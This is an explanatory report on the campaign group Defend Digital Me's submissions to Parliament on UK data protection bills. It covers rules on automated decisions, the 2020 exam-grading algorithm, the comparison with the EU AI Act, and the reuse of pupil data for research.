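# Defend Digital Me's submissions on UK data protection and AI law

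## The organisation, the three bills and the law they changed

Defend Digital Me is a campaign group in England that works on how schools, companies and government use children's personal data. Since 2017 it has briefed Parliament on three government bills to rewrite UK data protection law. The first became the Data Protection Act 2018. The government introduced the second, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), in 2022, but it fell in 2024 when the prime minister called a general election before Parliament had passed it. The Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill) followed in October 2024 and became law in June 2025. The group has repeatedly complained that existing rules on children's data are not enforced in education, and that ministers have responded by loosening them.

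Defend Digital Me's campaigners are teachers and parents, and the group was founded in 2015, according to its *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill, Committee Stage 2025* (2025), which is evidence on a separate bill. *Defend Digital Me*, a Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory entry last revised in July 2026, gives the founding year as 2016, but the group's own date is probably more reliable. The entry lists the group as still active, with a voluntary advisory council of academics, activists, professionals and parents. The group works on pupil records, education technology companies and the digital monitoring of pupils under Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme.

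Jen Persson directs the group. She also contributes to a working group on AI and education at the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights body separate from the EU, according to Guardians of Data's *Jen Persson*. openDemocracy's *Jen Persson*, an undated author profile, describes the group as a non-profit funded by the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, though that may have changed. None of these profiles gives the group's staff count or income.

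From early on, the group has had information that others lacked. In April 2018 the Education Policy Institute (2018), a think tank, wrote about government use of pupil records for immigration control and credited the "very limited transparency" that existed to the group's programme of Freedom of Information requests.

### The rules the bills amend

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about living people. In 2018 the main rules were in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied directly in the UK, while the Data Protection Act 2018 filled in the choices that the GDPR left to each country. Big Brother Watch's *The Data Protection Bill* (2017), a briefing by a civil liberties group, welcomed the update but warned that two separate laws could confuse the public about their rights. After Brexit the UK kept the regulation as domestic law,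 now called the UK GDPR. The DPDI and DUA Bills both covered much besides data protection, including digital identity checks. Their data protection clauses mostly amend the UK GDPR and the 2018 Act, which makes them hard to read alone.

The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is a company that handles data on the controller's instructions. When a school buys a homework app, the school is normally the controller of its pupils' records and the app company is the processor. If the company starts using those records to develop its own product, it becomes a controller too, with a controller's duties.

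A controller needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR listed six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, "vital interests" (roughly, protecting someone's life), a public task, and legitimate interests. State schools and government departments mostly rely on public task. Companies often use legitimate interests, the most flexible basis, which requires a balancing test. The controller must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the person concerned, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Both later bills proposed a list of "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which a controller could skip this test.

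Seven principles apply whatever the lawful basis. Controllers must use data lawfully, fairly and transparently; collect it for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones (purpose limitation); hold no more than they need; keep it accurate; delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it; and keep it secure. The seventh principle, accountability, requires them to be able to show that they comply with the other six. Special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or biometric identifiers, needs a further legal condition as well as a lawful basis.

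Much of the GDPR's text on children is in its recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Recital 38 states that children merit "specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks, particularly when their data is used for marketing or to build user profiles. Recital 71 covers solely automated decisions, meaning those taken with no meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It adds that such a measure "should not concern a child", but Article 22, the article it explains, has no such wording.

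Much of the group's case rests on that gap. In *Data Use and Access Bill, House of Commons Committee Stage (2025)* (2025), a briefing for MPs, Defend Digital Me argued that safeguards which the GDPR calls for were "left out of the UK 2018 drafting" and that the new bill would cut further. The first claim needs qualifying, because the recitals did apply in the UK in 2018, as part of the GDPR, and they still guide the reading of the UK GDPR. But Parliament declined to turn them into enforceable domestic rules. It has since done so in part for one recital. The House of Lords amended the DUA Bill so that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, must have regard to the fact that children merit specific protection. The ICO welcomed the change in its *Information Commissioner’s updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill*. The *Data (Use and Access)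 Act 2025* (2025) also requires companies whose online services children are likely to use to take the same point into account when they design how a service handles personal data.

### How an outside group reaches a bill

A government bill goes through the same stages in each House. Members debate its principle at second reading, examine it clause by clause in committee, and can amend it again at report stage. The two Houses then exchange amendments until they agree on one text, and Royal Assent makes it an Act.

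Only members can table amendments. An outside group can send written evidence, which officials circulate to the MPs on the bill committee, or persuade a member to adopt its wording. Defend Digital Me does both. Its March 2025 briefing contains finished amendments, with page references and an explanatory statement for any MP who might table them. Several are for "probing the intent" of the bill. An MP tables a probing amendment to make the minister explain a clause on the record, and usually withdraws it afterwards.

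The group's evidence on the 2018 Act was one of 58 written submissions to the Commons committee. UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the official page for the bill, lists it as DPB26, dated 16 March 2018. Newspaper publishers and press bodies sent an especially large number of the submissions. The table lists the documents that can be dated from parliamentary records, press coverage or the group's own references.

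| Date | Bill or consultation | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2017 | Data Protection Bill, Lords report stage | Article on the debate about pupils' rights |
| 16 March 2018 | Data Protection Bill, Commons committee | Written evidence DPB26 |
| September 2022 | DPDI Bill | Briefing for second reading |
| November 2023 | DPDI Bill | Briefing on education technology and pupil data |
| 28 November 2023 | DPDI Bill | Legal opinion by Stephen Cragg KC |
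| April 2024 | DPDI Bill, Lords committee | Open letter to Michelle Donelan |
| 17 November 2024 | DUA Bill | Statement of the group's view and call to action |
| 29 January 2025 | DUA Bill, Lords report stage | Article on amendments and ministerial commitments |
| February 2025 | Consultation on copyright and AI | Briefing on children's content |
| 9 March 2025 | DUA Bill, Commons committee | Briefing with draft amendments |

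Some of this material reached MPs. A newsletter from Defend Digital Me (2024) quotes the Labour MP Stephanie Peacock telling the DPDI Bill committee in May 2023 that stakeholders "from Which? to Defend Digital Me" feared for the principle of purpose limitation. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) records that the DUA Bill committee sat on 4 and 11 March 2025, so the version of the briefing dated 9 March came out after the first of its two sitting days.

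### The Cragg opinion

In November 2023, as the DPDI Bill neared the end of its time in the Commons, the group commissioned a legal opinion on it from Stephen Cragg KC, a senior barrister at Doughty Street Chambers. A legal opinion is written advice on a client's questions. It does not bind courts or ministers, but it gives peers and MPs an argument from someone with professional standing, and a small group without lawyers on its staff can cite it for years.

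Overall, Cragg concluded that the bill would move the law a long way from protecting people's rights and towards "a set of market standards", under which data becomes a product. Byline Times' *Government Urged to Drop Data Protection Reforms* reported this conclusion and a warning that a narrower definition of personal data would leave less of children's data protected by law. Ministers disagreed. In its written evidence, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No.2)*, the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation quotes the minister Paul Scully assuring MPs in April 2023 that high standards would remain.

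The remark about market standards is a judgement on the direction of a whole bill, so no court could test it as a proposition of law. It can only be as strong as Cragg's readings of particular clauses, such as those on automated decisions and safeguarding. Rights and markets are also less opposed than the remark suggests. Social Market Foundation's *The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024), from a think tank with no special interest in children, argued that the bill threatened fair markets by weakening data rights, which give customers bargaining power. Online gamblers, for instance, had used those rights to uncover how companies profiled them to maximise profits.

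When the DUA Bill replaced the DPDI Bill, the group told MPs that many of Cragg's remarks still applied. That was fair for the clauses ministers carried over, but not for the definition of personal data, which the new bill did not change.

### The April 2024 letter

By April 2024 the DPDI Bill was in committee in the House of Lords, and Defend Digital Me organised an open letter asking Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, to abandon it. Byline Times describes the signatories as expert groups, teaching unions and academics working on state education, data, technology and human rights. They believed the bill undermined all seven data protection principles, and wanted the government to protect pupils better under existing law.

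Their most technical objection was to the definition of personal data. It was arguably also the most important, because data protection law does not cover information outside that definition. Data is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified by means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The DPDI Bill would have made the test depend more on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person by reasonable means at the time, or ought to know that someone likely to receive the data could do so. Suppose a company holds logs of pupils' answers with the names removed, and only the school can match them to the pupils. Under the proposed test, the company would have had a stronger argument that the logs were not personal data in its hands. If that argument succeeded, the pupils would have had no data protection rights over the company's logs.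 5Rights Foundation objected to the same clause, while the Social Market Foundation asked only for the definition to be clarified.

The signatories also opposed removing the duty to appoint a data protection officer. Public authorities, including state schools, must have one, as must organisations that monitor people or handle special category data on a large scale. Parents can contact the officer, who advises on compliance and must not be instructed on how to do the job. The DPDI Bill would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" from the organisation's own management. Schools and other public bodies would still have needed someone in charge of data protection, but that person's independence would no longer have been guaranteed.

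The case against the bill was weaker on direct marketing. Defend Digital Me warned that the bill would give "succour to commercial organisations to increase levels of spam". The bill named direct marketing as an example of something that may be a legitimate interest, an idea taken from recital 47 of the GDPR. The balancing test still applied, and people kept their absolute right to object to marketing. Byline Times wrongly reported that direct marketing had joined the interests exempt from the test, which the bill listed in a separate paragraph. Moving the words from a recital into an article might well have emboldened marketers, but that is a smaller change than an exemption.

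The bill listed "democratic engagement" as a recognised legitimate interest, which would have let parties, candidates and elected representatives use the personal data of anyone aged 14 or over for campaigning without a balancing test. The threshold matches electoral registration in Scotland and Wales, where people vote in devolved elections at 16 and can register from 14. It made little sense for England, where nobody could then vote before 18, and it was hard to reconcile with recital 38. The signatories pointed out that the bill included no accompanying fact-checking or oversight.

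### What fell with the DPDI Bill

The bill never became law because ministers dropped it in the "wash-up", the last days before an election when the parties agree which bills to finish, as Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* recounts. The new Labour government introduced the DUA Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024. Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024) found the new bill very similar to the old one in many respects, though Travers Smith's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* judged its data protection reforms more limited.

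Three of the provisions that the letter attacked had been dropped. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that had opposed both bills, welcomed the removal of provisions including the changed definition of personal data, the wider scope for democratic engagement and the cuts to accountability requirements in its *Briefing Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025). The duty to appoint a data protection officer therefore survived. So did the existing threshold for refusing a person's request to see their data, which the DPDI Bill would have made easier to meet, and the post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, which it would have abolished. The paragraph on direct marketing came back in the DUA Bill and is now law.

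The election, not the letter, ended the DPDI Bill. The letter's influence on the redrafting is impossible to separate from that of other organisations that had made the same objections. Much that the group opposed returned in the redrafted Bill, including the recognised legitimate interests (except democratic engagement), the looser rules on automated decisions and the broad definition of scientific research. The group told MPs in March 2025, "This Bill takes things away but does not build better."

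Parliament passed the DUA Bill on 11 June 2025, and it received Royal Assent on 19 June, according to Michelmores' *The Data Use and Access Bill passes Parliament and Royal Assent* (2025). Peers had held it up for weeks in a dispute about the use of copyright works to train AI. Ministers brought the Act into force in stages, and most of its changes to data protection law took effect on 5 February 2026.

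## Automated decisions and the regulation of AI

Until 5 February 2026, UK law generally barred organisations from leaving important decisions about people to a computer. Defend Digital Me wanted Parliament to keep that ban and apply it more strictly to children. Parliament instead allowed most such decisions, provided the people affected can find out about them and challenge them.

### The old rule and the new one

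Article 22 of the UK GDPR (reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*) gave people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, including profiling, if those decisions had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit granted by law is a legal effect. Big Brother Watch (2025) lists effects on access to education, employment and health services as similarly significant. An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it, or if the person had explicitly consented. Decisions using special category data also required either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

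Article 22 did not ban profiling itself. A school could use software to predict which pupils would fail maths, as long as a teacher then made a real decision about what to do. Approving the software's output without thinking about it would not have counted as a real decision.

Clause 80 of the DUA Bill, now section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. If a decision uses only ordinary personal data, the controller no longer needs a contract, consent or specific legal authority to automate it, but must still have a lawful basis and follow the data protection principles.

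Article 22B imposes two restrictions. The first covers special category data, on much the same terms as before. The second prevents a controller that relies on a recognised legitimate interest, such as safeguarding vulnerable people, from taking a significant decision by computer alone. Recognised legitimate interests are a new basis for processing that needs no balancing test. Defend Digital Me had warned that combining this basis with automated decisions would be especially harmful, and the Act forbids that combination for significant decisions.

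Under Article 22C, a controller that automates a significant decision must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. They can also add to the safeguards by regulations, but cannot use that power to amend Article 22C. Both Houses must approve the regulations, which is a weak check in practice. MPs last refused to approve an instrument under this procedure in 1978, according to Big Brother Watch.

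The police have parallel rules with a wider exemption. A force can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, if it reconsiders the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. A teenager flagged by police software might therefore never learn of the decision.

Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) describes section 80 and looser rules on reusing data as together the most significant departure from the EU GDPR since Brexit. The new rules do not apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026.

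### The case for keeping the bar

Defend Digital Me's *Data Use and Access Bill, House of Commons Committee Stage* (2025) asked MPs to undo clause 80 and leave the prohibition in place, partly because the Bill "only makes provision for safeguards where sensitive data is used". This is wrong, because the safeguards in Article 22C cover every significant, solely automated decision based "entirely or partly on personal data", whether or not the data is sensitive. Big Brother Watch, which also opposed the clause, had read it correctly a month earlier, although it called the safeguards watered down. Defend Digital Me seems to have confused the safeguards with the restriction in Article 22B, most of which depends on special category data.

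The mistake obscured a better argument that the use of special category data is a poor guide to risk. Big Brother Watch pointed out that someone's name or occupation can act as a proxy for their sex, and a decision can depend on postcode, social class or regional accent without using any special category data. Schools hold a lot of this kind of information. Records of free school meals, attendance and exclusions are ordinary personal data in law, but together they describe a child's circumstances fairly closely.

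The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, argued in its *Policy briefing* (2025) that the change moves responsibility from companies, which previously had to show why automation was permissible, to individuals, who must now enforce their rights. It proposed that controllers tell people before and after an automated decision, explain in plain language how their own data influenced it, and respond to a challenge within a month. It also proposed that the human reviewer have the competence and authority to alter the decision. Section 80 contains none of this wording. Defend Digital Me had proposed something similar in 2021, a "Personal Exam Grade Explainer" that would tell students how their grade came about.

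The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which adding a human reviewer made participants 7% more likely to support using an automated system but generally made the decisions less accurate. The case for human review therefore rests more on accountability and having someone to appeal to than on better decisions.

Defend Digital Me cited Article 23(1) of the GDPR to support its complaint that the 2018 Act lacked safeguards. That article limits how far domestic law can restrict data rights, but it could not stop Parliament from rewriting the UK GDPR after Brexit. Section 14 of the Act also provided some safeguards. When an organisation relied on legal authority to automate a decision, it had to tell the person in writing, and the person had a month to ask it to reconsider the decision or make a new one with human involvement. The group was right, however, that the Act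 had no such protection specifically for children.

Its argument from recital 71, that such decisions "should not concern a child", goes back to the first of the three bills. In 2017 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the provisions on automated decisions "should not be allowable in connection with children". In support, the group cites a non-binding 2010 Council of Europe recommendation against profiling people who cannot freely consent, including children. It also cites guidelines in which the EU's data protection regulators advised organisations not to take such decisions about children as a rule. However, the regulators did not read recital 71 as an absolute ban, and accepted that some decisions might be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare.

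The recital probably carries less weight in the UK now that the article it explained has gone. The argument is stronger as policy than as law, because most of Article 22C depends on someone noticing a decision, understanding it and objecting, and children are less able than adults to do any of these. Their parents may not know that a decision was made.

### Student loans and children's services

Much of the group's evidence concerns decisions that people made, sometimes with a computer's help, so the old Article 22 would not have prevented them either.

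The student loans case involved students who told the Student Loans Company that they were estranged from their parents, which affects how much they can borrow. Citing a Guardian report from October 2018, Defend Digital Me says the company reportedly monitored some students' social media for evidence of contact with their parents. Several had their payments stopped, and some reportedly dropped out of university, without any finding of fraud. The group gives no figures. It summarises the case as "AI claiming to identify student loans fraud", but its longer account mentions no AI, adding only that computers increasingly do this kind of monitoring "elsewhere". The case is therefore poor evidence about clause 80, though it is a good example of intrusive surveillance by a public body.

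Hackney's Early Help Profiling System is a more relevant example. The London council commissioned it from a private company, Xantura, to identify families who might need support from children's services, and later scrapped it because it did not "realise the expected benefits". Defend Digital Me quotes a 2020 Alan Turing Institute report, which warned that machine learning models in children's social care could contain "dangerous blind-spots". The report reviewed the field and did not evaluate Hackney's system. Whether Article 22 applied in either form would depend on what happened after the software flagged a family. The decision was not solely automated if a social worker read the case and decided whether to act, but it may have been if staff routinely followed the score. The group does not say how many families were flagged, or how many were flagged wrongly, so the case does not show how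 much harm the system did.

The same difficulty affects two larger scandals that the group mentions. In the Post Office Horizon case, sub-postmasters were prosecuted on evidence from faulty accounting software. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because officials had wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. For the Dutch case, the group cites SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud that a court had stopped in 2020.

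The danger in these cases was that people trusted a computer too much. That supports a strict definition of meaningful human involvement, such as the one the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed. It is a much weaker argument for the old Article 22, because that article did not apply once a human had made a genuine decision, however bad.

### The 2020 exam grades under both versions of the law

The 2020 grades are the group's best-known example. After the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid, schools in England submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model based largely on each school's past results. A student's place in the ranking determined which of the adjusted grades they received.

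Ofqual's model put about 39% of A-level grades in England below those that schools had submitted. Defend Digital Me wrote that "almost 40% of students received grades lower than they had anticipated", but the figure is for grades, not students. The group also described "thousands of children" graded by algorithm, but nearly all A-level students had turned 18 by results day. Ofqual abandoned the model four days later, before GCSE results came out. Recital 71's protection for children would therefore have covered few of the students who received those A-level results.

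A grade that can lose someone a university place has a significant effect on them, so Article 22 applied if the decision was solely automated. Ofqual said it was not, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The ICO reported Ofqual's position in August 2020 without ruling on it, and added that organisations must use data fairly even when a decision is not automated. Students who threatened legal action disagreed with Ofqual. Teachers had supplied information to the model, but nobody looked at each student's calculated grade and decided whether it was right.

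The students had the better argument, although the teachers' rankings mean it is not conclusive. A teacher who ranked a student seventh out of twenty made a real judgement about that student, but did not know what grade that rank would produce and could not change the grade afterwards.

If a court had agreed with the students, Ofqual and the exam boards could have argued that the law authorised the decision, since Ofqual was acting under statutory powers and a ministerial direction. That would probably have satisfied the exception in Article 22. Section 14 of the 2018 Act would then have entitled each student to ask for a new decision with human involvement. The actual appeals process offered much less, because only schools could appeal, mostly over errors in data or procedure.

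If Ofqual graded students the same way today, the first dispute would again be whether the grades were automated decisions. The new instruction to consider profiling would help the students, because the model predicted how each of them would have performed. Offering an appeal would not make the original grade a human decision, because Article 22A refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision". The exam boards would no longer need an exception, since grades and a school's past results are not special category data, but they would still have to let students obtain human intervention and contest the result.

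For a national exam with statutory backing, section 80 would have changed little. It matters more where no law authorises the decision. If a sixth-form college wanted software to reject applicants without anyone reading their forms, it would have struggled to find an exception under Article 22. It could now use the software if it had a lawful basis and offered the four safeguards.

### The government's reply and the ICO's code

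In its human rights memorandum on the Bill, quoted by Big Brother Watch, the government gave the aim of clause 80 as "authorising ADM [automated decision-making] for all purposes" and justified it by the country's economic well-being. It accepted that the resulting increase in automated decisions could lead to discrimination, but expected most of the new decisions to come from private organisations, where the European Convention on Human Rights would not generally apply. State schools are public bodies, so this reasoning does not cover decisions they make about pupils.

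The government's impact assessment acknowledged that automated decisions were more likely to discriminate by "race, gender, and age" because of biases in past data. It responded that the Bill kept the limits on special category data. Of those three characteristics, only race is special category data, so this response does not address discrimination against young people.

In the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the Commissioner was broadly supportive and welcomed the government's decision to prioritise "these necessary reforms". Nine organisations, including Defend Digital Me, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Liberty and Privacy International, backed a Lords amendment to preserve Article 22. The amendment failed. By the Commons committee stage, the Ada Lovelace Institute was proposing improvements to clause 80, while Defend Digital Me and Big Brother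 Watch still wanted the clause removed.

Much now depends on a code of practice that the ICO has yet to finish. In June 2025 it promised a statutory code on AI and automated decisions within a year, covering transparency, bias and people's rights to redress, as Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code to facilitate automated decision making* reported. The regulations requiring the code came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). They also require guidance on children's personal data, as Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Data Protection Act 2018* (2026) notes. The ICO could use the code to put something like recital 71 into a document that courts must take into account.

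The code was still not final in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared. Meanwhile, the ICO has been revising its ordinary guidance. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), it opened a consultation on 31 March 2026, nearly two months after the new rules took effect. For at least those first weeks, schools and companies were allowed to automate more decisions before the ICO had settled its advice on how to do so.

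### The comparison with the EU AI Act

Data protection law matters more in the UK than in the EU because the UK has little other law governing AI. The government's 2023 white paper on AI proposed leaving regulation to existing regulators instead of passing a general AI law. The EU has kept its own Article 22 and added the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Defend Digital Me told MPs that this difference left British children less protected, because the EU treats AI in education as high risk and has banned some products that remain legal in the UK, including those for "emotional detection and predictive scoring".

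The group was right about emotion detection. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The group's example is a 2020 classroom product from ViewSonic, which claimed it could track every student's facial expression and identify one of five moods. The UK has no equivalent ban, although the ICO warned organisations in 2022 that such technology could discriminate against people.

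The AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and some predictions of criminality, but not software that predicts how pupils will perform. It classes systems as high risk if they decide admissions, assess learning or steer pupils towards a level of education. Schools can use high-risk systems that meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements were not in force when Defend Digital Me wrote in March 2025. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The requirements might not even have covered Ofqual's grading model, because a fairly simple statistical formula may not count as AI under the Act.

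### Consultations on AI

Defend Digital Me is documented to have addressed only one government consultation on AI, the copyright and AI consultation that closed in February 2025 and prompted the group's briefing on the use of children's work to train AI. There is no known response from the group to the 2023 white paper or to the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence in education* (2023), a call for evidence that ran from June to August of that year. There is also no known response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into AI regulation or the Commons Education Committee's inquiry into AI and education technology. The Education Committee's inquiry began in February 2026 and covers children's digital rights, according to Education Business' *New inquiry on technology's role in education launched* (2026). The committee was still hearing witnesses in July.

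Jen Persson has worked on AI more directly at the Council of Europe. According to Guardians of Data, her working group there published a critical report in 2022 on the implications of AI in education for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) then published a study arguing for a legal instrument on the subject.

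## Research exemptions and the reuse of pupil data

Companies that build AI for schools need data to train it on, and the Department for Education (DfE) holds named records on more than 20 million people in its National Pupil Database. Defend Digital Me argued that four clauses of the DUA Bill would together let the government give those records to AI companies without telling anyone. The records can reach companies with little notice to families, but this was already true before the Bill, and the four clauses changed less for school records than the group supposed.

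### What research status is worth

Data protection law makes generous exceptions for scientific research. An organisation whose use of data counts as research can reuse data it collected for another purpose, and keep it indefinitely. It can rely on a research condition to use special category data. It can also refuse some requests from people who want to see, correct or erase their data, or who object to its use. The ICO's *What are the research, archiving and statistics provisions?* (2026) lists all the exceptions.

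Under *Derogations etc for research, statistics and archiving* (2018), part of the 2018 Act, a researcher can refuse a request to see or correct data only if complying would prevent or seriously impair the research. A company also still needs a lawful basis, which research status does not provide.

### The four clauses

Clause 67 defines scientific research. Previously the term was explained only in recital 159 of the GDPR, which said it should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) presents this as a clarification and gives the example of a pharmaceutical company developing a vaccine.

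Defend Digital Me warned MPs of "endless commercial exploitation for product development or targeted marketing" under the label of research. This overstates the risk of marketing, because the work must still be scientific, and the existing recital on research already covered much product development. But Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer whom the group quotes, was right that moving a recital into the body of the law changes its status. The group asked MPs to move recital 57 into the body of the law too, so that organisations could not collect extra data solely to identify someone.

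**Clause 68** deals with consent. Researchers often cannot say at the outset everything they will do with data, so another recital already allowed people to consent to an area of research instead of a particular study. The Act puts this "broad consent" into an article, on the conditions that the purposes cannot be fully identified at the time, that asking for broad consent fits the ethical standards of the field, and that people can agree to only part of the research where its purposes allow.

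UK Biobank shows why researchers want consent to cover studies that have not yet been designed. Half a million volunteers gave it samples and health information for such studies, and its counsel, Jonathan Sellors, supported the DPDI Bill's research changes when he gave evidence to MPs in May 2023. However, the government accepts in its factsheet that researchers do not often use consent as their lawful basis. The DfE does not use it for the school census, the termly collection that feeds the National Pupil Database, so clause 68 does not affect those records.

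Broad consent could matter for other research on children. UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Amendments* lists a proposal, signed by Baroness Jones of Whitchurch while Labour was in opposition, to exclude children from broad consent. She later led the DUA Bill in the Lords as a minister, and the Act has no such exclusion.

Clause 71 rewrites the rules on purpose limitation. The UK GDPR already treated research as compatible with a controller's original purpose for collecting data, as long as the safeguards in Article 89 were in place. The Act keeps that rule and moves it to a new Article 8A. Defend Digital Me told MPs that clauses 68 and 71 would together "stretch" people's consent to purposes they had never agreed to. For research, Article 8A is stricter than the text it replaced, because a controller that originally relied on consent can no longer treat research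 as automatically compatible and will generally need fresh consent.

The group also complained that the Bill left out Article 89's "hard-wired" safeguards. The Bill repealed Article 89, but section 86 of the Act replaced it with Articles 84B and 84C, which research reuse must comply with. Researchers may use identifiable data only if they cannot do the research without it. They must limit the data they use, for instance by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation). They may not do research that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress or, except in approved medical research, use the data to make decisions about particular people. Most of these rules come from Article 89 and section 19 of the 2018 Act. The group seems to have relied on a different paragraph, under which controllers must consider "the existence of appropriate safeguards" when their new purpose is not on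 the approved list.

Clause 77 concerns what organisations must tell people about the use of their data. Article 13 of the UK GDPR applies when an organisation collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else. Article 14 already excused an organisation from informing people if that would take disproportionate effort. Article 13 had no equivalent for reuse, and clause 77 added one, limited to research, archiving and statistics. Clause 77 also changed Article 14, but the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* state that those changes make no material difference.

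An organisation that uses the new exemption must still publish the information it would have sent. In its draft guidance *What are the exemptions for research*, the ICO also expects the organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks. Whether informing people would take disproportionate effort depends partly on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards, so organisations with the largest databases can make that claim most easily. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Second Marshalled List of Amendments* includes Viscount Colville's proposal to remove the number of people from these factors, because AI developers who scrape data from the internet could otherwise benefit from having taken so much.

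### One pupil's record under the old and new rules

Suppose the DfE wants to give a company the census record of a ten-year-old girl, along with millions of others, to train a maths tutoring product. The record contains her name, ethnicity, absences and eligibility for free school meals. Her parents gave most of this information to her school, which had to pass it to the DfE.

The DfE would first need a legal power to share the record, which none of the four clauses provides. That power comes from education regulations, which ministers widened in 2013 to allow sharing for research and analysis that promotes children's education or well-being. The company would need its own lawful basis, probably legitimate interests, with a balancing test that gives weight to the girl's age. The Act states that a compatible purpose does not by itself make the use of data lawful.

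The company would then have to show that it was doing research. Under the old rules it could have cited recital 159, and under the new ones it can cite an article that expressly includes commercial work, which helps but may not be enough. The ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026), also draft guidance, proposes four criteria. The work should aim at a meaningful advance for the whole field, follow a scientific method, tackle a problem whose answer is uncertain even to experts, and produce knowledge that others could use. Merely customising existing technology counts against a company unless it is unclear whether the customisation is possible. A company that fine-tuned an existing language model on pupil records would probably not qualify as doing research.

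A company with a real technical question might well meet the ICO's draft criteria. The ICO's example is a facial recognition company that studies why its product is less accurate for some groups and uses the findings to improve it. By the same reasoning, a tutoring company could study why its product works badly for pupils who are still learning English. The ICO (2026) consulted on these drafts until 5 May 2026 and particularly asked for views on the new criteria, so they could still change.

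If the project did qualify, the DfE could treat the sharing as compatible under either set of rules. The company would almost certainly have to do without the girl's name, and it could not use her record to decide what she should be taught. The ICO consulted from August to October 2026 on further draft guidance about how far the rest of the record must be disguised, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). Her ethnicity has extra protection because it is special category data, which the 2018 Act allows to be used under the research condition only if the research is in the public interest.

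Clause 77 makes almost no difference to this girl's parents. The DfE got her record from the school and the company would get it from the DfE, so Article 14 applies to both, and both could already have claimed that telling families would take disproportionate effort. The group's argument is therefore wrong about what the Bill changed, but it is fairly accurate about what could happen, since the DfE could publish a notice on a website that the parents have no reason to visit, and share the record.

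Even so, the excuse ought to be weak for a child still at school, since her school can email her parents in minutes. It is much stronger for a 40-year-old former pupil whose address the DfE does not have.

A tutoring app would have given the group a better example. If a tutoring company was itself the controller and collected a pupil's answers directly from her, Article 13 would previously have required it to tell her before reusing them for research. Now it can claim the exemption, though a company that can message all its users will struggle to show that telling them would take disproportionate effort. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed in the Lords that the exemption should never apply to children's data. The group offered MPs almost identical wording in March 2025, but the Act does not contain it.

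### The record of the National Pupil Database

The group's evidence is mostly about what the DfE has already done. The group dates the problem to 2012, when it says the DfE opened a previously internal database to a wide range of third parties. This is roughly right about the scale of the change, which ministers proposed in 2012 and made in 2013, but university researchers had already been using the data for years.

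The DfE has released identifying data more than 2,500 times since 2012, by the group's count. Recipients have included academics, journalists, charities, think tanks and a company that made heat maps of school admissions for estate agents. The number of releases is a poor measure of how many children were affected, because one release can contain a handful of records or several million. The DfE told Parliament in 2017 that it did not keep records of the number of children in past extracts.

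The group also gives different totals for the number of people in the database. Its March 2025 briefing gives 21 million in connection with a 2020 audit, 25 million citing the group's May 2024 briefing, and 23 million, apparently as a current figure. The database grows every year, so 25 million is probably the best of the three for 2024.

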